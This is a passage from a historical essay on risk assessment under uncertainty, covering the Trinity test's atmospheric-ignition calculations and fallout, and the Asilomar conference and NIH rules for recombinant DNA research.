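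While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe looked at whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He also thought some of the assumptions in Teller's calculation were unjustified. Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. In 1982 Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and would not have bothered with the train journey.

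Bethe credited Teller with having the question checked again anyway. Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Bethe considered Konopinski's calculations much better than his own. Bethe did not date this work, but he insisted that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test.

There is little documentation from before the test. Later documents refer to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. The report people usually cite, LA-602, which those two wrote with Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the explosion. Most of the other evidence comes from memoirs and interviews. It's reasonable to suppose that Oppenheimer had seen much the same argument by July 1945, but LA-602 can't prove that he had.

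The closest thing to an assessment from the time is Teller's letter to Fermi of 31 October 1945. Teller was promoting a much larger fusion bomb, and he wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of it igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Promoting the larger bomb gave him a motive to place the doubt in the past. Still, he had raised the question himself, and three months after Trinity he remembered the answer as good but not certain.

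On the night of the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said Fermi didn't believe it could and was trying to relieve the tension. Bethe thought a few people may have taken the bet. He said ignition hadn't crossed his own mind as he watched. He was worried that a component he had helped design would fail and that the bomb would fizzle.

James Conant, a chemist on the project's policy committee, was less sure. The flash was far brighter and longer than he expected, and he wrote afterwards that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire, which people had joked about a few minutes earlier. Conant had to take Bethe's calculation on trust, and so did Compton. According to Bethe, Compton never saw his figures or Konopinski's, and so kept worrying after the physicists at Los Alamos had stopped.

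### Gains and losses

Hot air could sustain a nuclear burn only if fusion released energy faster than the air lost it. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out to show that the air would lose energy faster at any temperature.

The three men began with the energy that fusion could supply. Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they react only if they collide very fast, which requires very high temperatures. Nobody had measured how often such collisions cause a reaction, and the calculation depended heavily on that number. Their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever there was doubt, so they assumed that each nucleus presented a target as big as its physical size and that every hit caused a reaction. Measurements for neutrons and alpha particles (helium nuclei) striking nitrogen peaked at only about a sixteenth of the value they assumed. They also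 assumed that each reaction released as much usable energy as any plausible version of it could, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

Next the physicists considered how the air would lose energy. At such temperatures, electrons separate from their atoms and give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists understood this process well enough to calculate the energy loss with some confidence, although their estimate of the energy gain rested on a guess.

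Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the air's energy loss to its energy gain from fusion the "safety factor". It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. Even there, on assumptions chosen to favour ignition, the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. The three men found the shrinking margin disquieting.

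A factor of 1.6 is a small margin when an important input is unmeasured. But the air would first have to reach that temperature across a region large enough to sustain the reaction. According to the abstract of LA-602, quoted by Inside Science, this would be impossible without bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". Even with such a bomb, more energy would be lost through Compton scattering, in which hot electrons transfer energy to passing light.

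Bethe made the point about temperature publicly in 1946, after scientists wrote to ask him whether the atomic bombs the US Navy planned to explode at sea that year might ignite the water. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, which is about 1/100,000 of the temperature at which the margin in LA-602 is smallest.

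Bethe also treated stars as a natural experiment. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and stars contain all the elements abundant in air and water. If any of those elements reacted readily at that temperature, the stars would already have used them up or would shine much more brightly. Even the faster reactions in the Sun take millions of years. Stars are also a harsher test than a bomb, because their outer layers trap radiation that would escape from a fireball. But Bethe pointed out that astronomers knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory, so he used the stars only as supporting evidence for the calculation.

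The two arguments could fail in different ways. If nitrogen proved much more reactive than anyone supposed, the safety margin of 1.6 might disappear, but the air near a bomb would still be far too cool to ignite. Even if a bomb somehow ran much hotter than planned, the air would lose energy through X-rays faster than fusion produced it. The atmosphere could have ignited only if the physicists were badly wrong about both nitrogen's reactivity and the bomb's temperature, or had missed something altogether.

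LA-602 ends by acknowledging a remote chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself in the air. It adds that even a burn that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complicated and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations.

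In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee did some of that work, building an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who ran the experiments, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the experiments, done years after the United States began exploding atomic bombs, showed fusion to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

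### Three in a million

Compton's reported limit of three in a million does not come from any of these calculations. Pearl Buck published it in "The bomb – the end of the world?", a 1959 article for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In the passage that Inside Science reproduces, her wording is "approximately three in one million". Buck added that calculation had put the chance slightly lower, so the project went ahead. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck's own wording supports three in a million. (AI researchers have since named a "Compton constant" after this episode, for the probability of losing control of advanced AI.)

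According to Buck, Compton set a limit and a calculation came in just under it. The second claim is hard to believe. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, a method that doesn't produce a probability. A result just inside the limit would also be a remarkable coincidence. And if Compton never saw the calculations, as Bethe said, he was in no position to report their result.

Ball also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the remarks that Buck attributes to Compton repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But the first claim, that Compton set three in a million as the highest chance of destroying the world he would accept, could still be true. He would not have needed a calculation to choose that limit, since it is a question of value.

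In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, repeated the number in the *Bulletin*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and wanted someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe's statement that ignition was not a matter of probabilities, published in 1976, was his answer to Dudley.

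Meanwhile, the US government had asked Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, one of its two nuclear weapons laboratories, to respond. The laboratory's director described new calculations in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted five times as readily as their size would suggest, and simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, several times larger than any real nuclear explosion. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. The staff also simulated a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, and the reactions added 0.006% to its energy.

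A weapons laboratory had an interest in reaching this answer, but Batzel could also cite measurements published in ordinary physics journals. Physicists had by then measured how nitrogen nuclei react at around the energy where they can touch, and the results fitted the theory Teller and Bethe had relied on. Batzel wrote that he knew of no way to produce even 10% of the temperature required. In 1979 two Livermore physicists published the conditions under which an ocean could burn. The ocean would need about twenty times as much deuterium as real oceans contain, and igniting it would take a bomb some 400,000 times more powerful than the largest anyone has exploded.

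Dudley accepted some of the criticism and suggested other ways a runaway reaction might start. The *Bulletin*'s editor replied himself, joking that he might not be able to contain the chain reaction if Bethe answered. Such exchanges are hard to end because physicists can rule out only the mechanisms someone has proposed, and a critic can always propose another.

### "Impossible", and possibly wrong

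Bethe's wording changed over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time magazine, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In March 1946 he wrote that bombs of the existing design were safe "by enormous margins", and that a detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved one. By 1976 he was saying that ignition was impossible and always had been.

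Some of this is hindsight, and some reflects thirty years of better measurements. But certainty and doubt are also compatible here, by Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between frequency and probability. The physicists could conclude that the air could not ignite and still accept that they might have made a mistake in reaching that conclusion. Similarly, an accountant might say that a company cannot run out of money this year, because its reserves exceed every bill it could receive, and then, without contradicting herself, ask a colleague whether she has forgotten a bill. Philosophers have since expressed this kind of doubt as a formula.

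Three in a million is too high a probability for something that the laws of physics forbid, but it looks far too low as the chance that a new and complicated calculation with an unmeasured input contains a serious mistake. Dudley treated the figure as the physical chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which annoyed Bethe.

In March 1946, before the Navy's tests, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman argued in a letter to Bethe that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what will happen when people push far into new territory. Bridgman was an authority on high pressures and won a Nobel Prize for that work later that year, but he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He also feared that if it came out that the physicists had relied on flimsy evidence,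 a public backlash might end scientific freedom.

Bethe's article that month answers part of this well. He denied that the physicists were far into new territory. The particles around a bomb have less energy than those routinely used in the laboratory, and the theory for extrapolating to lower energies had held up whenever anyone tested it on light nuclei. He thought the greatest danger in such an estimate was a resonance, a particular energy at which two nuclei react much more readily than usual. So he assumed the strongest resonance that could exist, and the result still fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

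An expert who might be wrong can do little more than name a possible error, assume it is real and recalculate. This doesn't address the errors that nobody can name, which were the ones that bothered Bridgman. Bethe conceded in the same article that some scientists might see a remote chance of a mistake in the theory, but he thought the danger of a war fought with atomic bombs was immeasurably greater.

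David Hawkins, who wrote the official technical history of Los Alamos in 1947, said that "science and common sense" gave assurance that the atmosphere could not be ignited. But he allowed that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, because matter can in principle turn into energy.

### How good were these experts?

Nobody can test a forecast that the world will not end on many worlds to see how often it is right. But the physicists who made this forecast also made other predictions about the same bomb, which can be checked against measurements from the Trinity test.

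The physicists were much less confident about the bomb itself than about the atmosphere. Just before the test, Bethe gave the Trinity staff a talk on everything they knew and didn't know about the bomb. The physicist Frederick Reines came away dejected and recalled that "it seemed as though we didn't know anything", according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. Many of the staff doubted that the bomb would work at all. Bethe was gloomy about the bomb in the same week that he was certain it wouldn't ignite the air, which suggests that his confidence about ignition was not just a matter of temperament.

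The planners expected the explosion to yield the equivalent of between 100 and 10,000 tons of TNT. On 10 July 1945, six days before the test, they put the most probable figure at 4,000 tons. Scientists who were not directly involved ran a betting pool on the yield, and most guessed low. Oppenheimer reportedly chose 200 tons, and also bet ten dollars that the bomb would not go off. Teller chose about 45,000. Isidor Rabi, a consultant, won with 18,000, which he picked because the low numbers were taken by the time he arrived.

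On the day, Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed him ten miles away, and from how far they moved he estimated 10,000 tons. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, gives an older figure from radiochemical analysis of about 21,000 tons and a modern one of 25,000, plus or minus 2,000. The official best guess was therefore too low by a factor of about six, and the true yield was more than twice the top of the range used for planning. (In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb gave 15 megatons instead of the expected six, according to a caption in the reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb.)

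The physicists had also misjudged a fusion question close to the one about air. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but they later found it very difficult. Luckily, they had overestimated how easily fusion would start, and nitrogen is much harder to ignite than deuterium.

These experts' best guesses could therefore be wrong by a large factor, even about a device they had designed themselves. The ignition argument still worked because it did not rely on a best guess. Its central claim was supposed to hold at any temperature, so it did not matter that the bomb was six times more powerful than expected. The argument also needed only a value for how readily nitrogen reacts that was certainly too high.

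The safety planners also left a margin by preparing for yields of up to 20,000 tons of TNT, five times the most probable figure, but the modern estimate of Trinity's yield is higher still. Known physics supported the limit on nitrogen reactions, because the size of a nucleus limits how often it is likely to be hit. The 20,000-ton figure relied instead on judgement about how well a new device might work, made by people who mostly expected it to perform poorly.

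### Fallout

The physicists paid much less attention to the people living nearby, to whom a higher yield mattered most, than to ignition. Teller raised ignition three years before the test, and several of the world's best theorists worked on it. An explosion can also produce fallout, radioactive debris that drifts away and settles. According to General Groves, as Atomic Archive reports, Los Alamos physicist Joseph Hirschfelder first suggested that fallout might be a real problem only six months before the test.

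The physicists had understandable reasons for treating ignition and fallout differently. Ignition would have killed everyone, and a few people could study it with calculations on paper. Fallout depended on the wind, the rain, the soil under the tower and a yield that nobody could predict. But fallout was by far the more likely hazard, since any successful test would create radioactive debris, whereas the physicists had judged ignition almost certainly impossible in 1942 and largely finished studying it.

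The planners mainly relied on the weather. They wanted a wind that would carry the cloud away from inhabited areas, and no rain afterwards to wash debris down in one place. As a fallback, 160 soldiers waited north of the site with enough vehicles to evacuate ranches and towns. At least 20 men from military intelligence were in towns up to 100 miles away with instruments to record the blast, partly so that the Army would have evidence if anyone sued.

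The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had recommended 18–19 or 20–21 July, with 12–14 July as second choice. He listed 16 July only as a possibility. On 30 June the project's leaders chose the 16th anyway, because it was the earliest date by which every division could be ready. There was a thunderstorm the night before the test. Oppenheimer and Groves went outside every few minutes to look at the sky, and the test slipped from 4:00 to 5:30 in the morning.

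Hubbard's forecast of light winds and a clearing sky arrived at 4:45. He and Kenneth Bainbridge, who ran the test, discussed it by telephone with Oppenheimer and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell. One vote against would have stopped the test, and nobody cast one. This final go/no-go decision was based on the weather. Compton, who was supposedly responsible for enforcing the three-in-a-million limit, took no part in it. Oppenheimer had invited him by coded telegram on 5 July to a "fishing trip" any time after the 15th.

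The cloud drifted northeast over ranches and small towns. Monitors found high radiation in some places where people lived, but the Army evacuated nobody and told the public that an ammunition store had exploded. Cattle on the nearby range developed burns, and their hair grew back white. Because nobody had told them not to, families went on drinking rainwater collected from their roofs and eating food they had grown in the path of the cloud.

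Reines later reviewed the evidence on what determines how far the debris travels in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, written for Los Alamos when officials were asking whether more tests would endanger American lives and property. The review came too late for people in New Mexico. No one had followed their health systematically, so researchers have had to reconstruct their doses from old measurements and interviews. In 2020 a team at the US National Cancer Institute concluded that the fallout had probably caused some cancers, although most cancers among the state's 1945 residents would have happened without it. Congress began compensating people downwind of the later Nevada tests in 1990 but did not include those downwind of Trinity until 2025.

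## How did biologists set rules for recombinant DNA at Asilomar?

To make recombinant DNA, biologists usually splice a gene from one species into a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the new gene every time it divides. A bacterium with a frog gene is still almost entirely a bacterium, because less than one part in a thousand of its DNA comes from the frog (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 1983).

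In 1973, biologists did not know whether a foreign gene would work in a bacterium or what it might do there. They therefore could not calculate a worst case the way physicists had when they considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. In *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), Pollack recalls fearing that the experiment might cause cancer in people.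 He and a colleague drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment. He then organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the hundred or so participants found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans. SV40 had accidentally contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and what was known about several million recipients suggested no change in their cancer rates. This was reassuring about the virus, but there were no such data on people exposed to gut bacteria that carried its genes.

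The participants also disagreed about how much risk to accept. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the number of lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work or to the fame it might bring.

Meanwhile the technique was becoming much easier. Biologists had found an enzyme that cut DNA so that the ends of any two pieces would stick together. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer described what it could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a yearly research meeting in New Hampshire. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two younger researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside about half an hour on the last morning, and those present voted to write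 to the National Academy of Sciences.

In a draft of that letter, Singer and Soll (1973) warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked the Academy to set up a committee to consider the problem.

### The pause

The Academy gave the job to Berg, who met six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. They decided to ask biologists everywhere to stop some of the work. The request appeared that July in an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It had eleven signatures and is usually called the Berg letter.

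The signers asked for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment. The first would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The second would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. In both cases the signers feared that a new gene might spread from a laboratory strain into bacteria living in people, animals or plants, because *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. They also asked scientists to weigh carefully a third type of experiment, which would add ordinary animal DNA to bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses.

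The signers admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. They still had a decent argument for waiting, because an experiment postponed in 1974 could go ahead in 1975, while nobody could be sure of eliminating a bacterium once it had escaped and multiplied.

The signers had no power to enforce the halt. Some scientists welcomed it, including Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who pledged to stop experiments he had already begun and argued for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, wished the statement had been "presented less pompously". *Nature* had dropped a word when it printed the letter, which made it look as if the signers wanted to ban research Anderson had been doing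 for years. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, signed for mixed reasons. Fredrickson reports one account in which Berg refused Cohen a place on the committee, and Cohen threatened to write his own letter because he feared the committee would single out his field.

When the international conference opened to decide whether to end the pause, biologists had thought much more about the risks but had few new measurements of them. The signers had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, but the committee did not meet until the day after the conference. Some questions could also be answered only by the experiments that the signers had asked people not to do.

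### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, some 90 of them American, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen them, and nearly all were molecular biologists, which critics have objected to ever since. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Three working groups had each tried to classify the experiments in one area by risk. The group on plasmids and bacterial viruses produced a long report with detailed precautions for many classes of experiment. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood the schedule and arrived without a report, so its members wrote a one-page report on the Sunday night before the meeting. They thought most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, added a second page in dissent,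 saying that nobody should begin until weakened carriers for the DNA were available. A day later, the group unanimously amended its report to endorse biological barriers as well.

The third group considered DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. It identified three ways such DNA could do harm: the gene might make a poison in the bacterium, it might help the bacterium cause disease or live in new places, or the DNA itself might enter the cells of an animal or plant. No member could say how likely any of these was. They sorted experiments into three levels of hazard and set precautions for each, arbitrarily in Fredrickson's view. They gave the highest level to "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist inserts random fragments of an organism's DNA without knowing what they contain.

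No harm had been observed, so people relied on what they already knew, which varied from person to person. Anderson asked members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience. Anderson, who had seen real epidemics, saw a large gap between a harmless laboratory strain and a dangerous one. He later called the participants "innocents abroad", considering hazards "that were not even known to exist". Many molecular biologists had little training in disease. They could imagine many accidents but had no theory to rule any of them out.

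They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Watson had signed the Berg letter, but on the second day he called for ending the pause without imposing the plasmid report's detailed restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Very little had, so if ignorance justified a pause in July, it still did in February. Watson could have replied that ignorance might then justify a pause indefinitely. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge asked whether anyone believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard". Nobody could prove that it could, but the same is true of most laboratory work.

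Self-interest also mattered. Specialists feared that biologists from other specialties would restrict their work, and few laboratories had the high-containment rooms that the strictest rules would require.

A panel of lawyers changed the mood on the Wednesday evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary, and that the public, through government, would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how a court might hold them liable for an accident, including through negligence and strict liability, under which someone can owe damages without being careless. He added that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. The lawyers offered no evidence about bacteria, so the hazard was as uncertain as before. But Fredrickson, who listened to the tapes, thought the session made the scientists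 determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement.

The next morning, the organizers had until noon to get their statement approved. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner proposed a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. The scientists then argued over which experiments needed which safeguards until the lunch bell, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson voted in favour, and said fifteen years later that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. Because the vote was so rushed,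 its near-unanimity is only weak evidence that the scientists agreed about the risks, though it is good evidence that they wanted to resume work under some rules.

### Barriers in place of estimates

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is based on two principles. Scientists should make containment part of the design of every experiment and match its strength "as closely as possible" to the estimated risk. The five organisers admitted that these risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

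They could make progress despite this because Brenner and others had promoted biological containment at the meeting. This means using bacteria, and carriers for the DNA, that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. It added a second barrier to physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. The organisers expected biological containment to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

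A simple product, which the organisers did not write down, shows why this helped:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{escape}) \times P(\text{survival} \mid \text{escape}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{survival})$$

The chance that a bacterium causes harm is the product of three factors: the chance that it escapes, the chance that it or its new DNA then persists outside the laboratory, and the chance that it does harm if so. In 1975 nobody could estimate the third factor, but assuming the worst, that every bacterium that persists does harm, still gives an upper bound on the risk. For example, with invented numbers, if one bacterium in a thousand escapes and one escaped bacterium in a million persists, the chance of harm from any one bacterium is at most one in a billion. The first two factors can be measured, at least in principle, without knowing whether the inserted gene is dangerous.

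Containment with weakened bacteria can fail if the barriers are weaker than they look. A laboratory also grows enormous numbers of bacteria, so even if each one has only a tiny chance of surviving outside, the chance that at least one survives may not be tiny. The inserted DNA might also help the bacterium survive, so tests of the bacterium without that DNA could be misleading. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that biologists knew little about how laboratory strains fared outside, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They therefore told investigators to test weakened bacteria rigorously before relying on them.

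The organisers set out four classes of containment:

| Class | When to use it | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards can be assessed accurately and should be minimal | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| Low risk | The organism is new, but available information suggests it will not be appreciably more harmful | Restricted access, and cabinets for work likely to create airborne droplets |
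| Moderate risk | The organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, and weakened bacteria |
| High risk | The disease or disruption could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Berg and colleagues called shotgun experiments, which used random fragments of DNA, the most difficult to assess. They put experiments with DNA from warm-blooded animals in the moderate class, with weakened bacteria, and those with DNA from cold-blooded animals in the low class, unless the animal made something known to be dangerous. They reasoned that the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people. No one had measured how often such viruses occurred or whether they could escape by this route. The organisers ranked the experiments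 by a plausible analogy, so they could judge which were probably riskier but not how risky any of them was.

The biologists at Asilomar thought no available containment was good enough for some experiments, and asked scientists to defer them. These involved DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, toxin genes, or more than 10 litres of any culture whose product might be harmful. The 10-litre limit, like the early rule for the empty zone around a reactor, used an easily measured quantity in place of a probability that nobody could measure.

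The organisers described all the assignments as interim, to be revised "upward or downward" with experience, and proposed yearly meetings to reconsider them. They wanted the strictest protection at the start because people knew least then. Fermi's group in Chicago had also begun cautiously, but they could tell from each night's readings how close the pile was to the danger point. The biologists had no such measurement, so if a year passed without an accident, they would not be able to tell whether the work was harmless or the barriers were holding.

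### From a show of hands to federal rules

The NIH committee, soon known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, met on 28 February, the day after the conference ended. It adopted the provisional statement, which scientists had approved by a show of hands, as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. This made compliance close to a condition of their grants.

The committee spent most of 1975 turning the statement into detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, by then the NIH director, held a public meeting on the draft in February 1976, asked the committee further questions and decided on the final text himself. NIH issued its Guidelines that June. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, and specified which combination each kind of experiment required. They also prohibited some experiments.

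NIH could impose the Guidelines only on institutions it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, but private companies could still ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either house. Some towns made the Guidelines mandatory themselves. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first, acting on the advice of a board of local citizens.

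### What the evidence showed

In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, could become dangerous. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. According to Talbot, the experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

This was still expert judgment, but better informed. The experts at Falmouth were judging one well-studied bacterium, whereas those at Asilomar had to consider anything that anyone might make. Some of the evidence had been available at Asilomar, where Anderson and a colleague presented experiments indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group's long report contained similar calculations, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb either.

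Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, led a direct test of the fear about viruses, checking whether *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse virus could infect mice with it. The live bacteria did not infect the mice. The test was fairly sensitive, since very little of the virus itself is enough to infect a mouse. But it covered only one virus in one kind of bacterium, so how much it reassured people about other viruses and bacteria depended on how similar they thought those were.

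Their team published the results in 1979. NIH had already begun to relax the rules on 22 December 1978, after two rounds of proposals and a public hearing. The revised Guidelines lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those in the least hazardous classes. NIH then revised them about every three months, mostly to relax them further. The Berg letter had called for a programme of risk-assessment experiments in 1974, but NIH did not publish its formal plan for one until 1979. NIH therefore based the first big relaxation mainly on the Falmouth consensus and several years of work without an accident.

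By 1983 the record was much longer. Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones in over ten years, and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. If each of a million clones had the same small chance $p$ of causing noticeable harm, the chance of seeing no harm would be about $e^{-1{,}000{,}000\,p}$. That falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds three in a million, so a higher value would be hard to believe. But the clones were not all alike, and the record provides the least evidence about the experiments that worried people most, because the Guidelines had prohibited them or required the strongest barriers.

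### Was the caution justified?

Many biologists came to think the fear had been unfounded. By late 1977 some who had raised the alarm were calling it exaggerated and opposing new legislation. The feared epidemics and cancers never appeared, and the rules had made researchers look for scarce and expensive laboratories to do work that turned out to be harmless.

Fredrickson thought this was the wrong way to judge. He wanted to ask only what was reasonable in 1975 and to exclude everything learned afterwards, including the absence of accidents and the benefits of the research. That seems right as far as it goes, since buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. Fredrickson had issued the Guidelines himself, so he was hardly neutral, but his test also excludes the evidence most favorable to NIH.

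By that test, the 1974 pause looks reasonable. It lasted about seven months, covered two types of experiment, and addressed a harm that might have been irreversible. The rules that followed are harder to defend in full. Relevant evidence about K-12 was available at Asilomar, and a group with more infectious disease experts might have made better use of it. The first major relaxation of the rules did not come until eighteen months after the Falmouth meeting. A critic can accept that ignorance justified caution and still object that some of the ignorance was avoidable.

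It is easy, however, to exaggerate how much the rules held back the field. Bacteria were making human insulin and growth hormone within a few years of the meeting. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of regulation around Boston, Scheffler (2025) argues that local rules on recombinant DNA enabled the biotechnology industry there to operate and did not hinder research. The region now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

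Scheffler's history is one of several that appeared around the fiftieth anniversary, when scientists and historians returned to Asilomar. Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise that meeting, said the 1975 conference had become a "mythical sort of event", according to Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, part of this new work, complicates the familiar story by tracing the discussion back to a summer school in Sicily in 1971, two years before the Gordon Conference. Berg described his research there, and about eighty people sat up until midnight, drinking beer and debating the hazards of genetic engineering.

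Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence from Asilomar of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have improved the discussion of deliberate misuse. The containment argument doesn't cover such misuse, because it assumes that everyone is trying to keep the organism in. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy more in its model of scientists governing themselves than in any particular rule.

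### The proposed replacement

The 1976 Guidelines, much revised, are still in force, but NIH plans to replace them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft biosafety policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH had issued no final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after final publication, so the present Guidelines will apply until at least June 2027.

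The draft's main change is to which experiments the rules cover. Since 1976 the Guidelines have applied to experiments that use a particular technique, recombinant (and now also synthetic) DNA. A laboratory growing a dangerous natural virus could therefore fall outside the Guidelines, while one adding a harmless gene to a harmless bacterium was covered. The draft covers biomedical laboratory research that involves a known or potential risk to human health, including work with natural organisms that cause disease. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

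NIH also wants to reduce oversight where experience has been reassuring. Its draft rules, compared with the current ones in a table in NIH (2026), would let one member of a local biosafety committee approve some low-risk work that the whole committee must now review. Institutions now need NIH's permission to lower the containment for any project. Under the draft, they would need it only for the two most dangerous groups of organisms, and only for the first such request. In return, they would have to publish all their reports of laboratory incidents, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH.

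## How have reviews of gain-of-function research dealt with missing data?

NIH's draft biosafety policy covers how carefully laboratories work, but the US government has also had to decide whether some gain-of-function experiments should happen at all. Since 2011 it has tried an expert board, a thousand-page analysis and case-by-case review, and in July 2026 it banned funding for a whole class of work. At every stage, officials lacked the figure they most wanted, the probability that an altered virus would escape and cause a pandemic.

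### The bird flu papers

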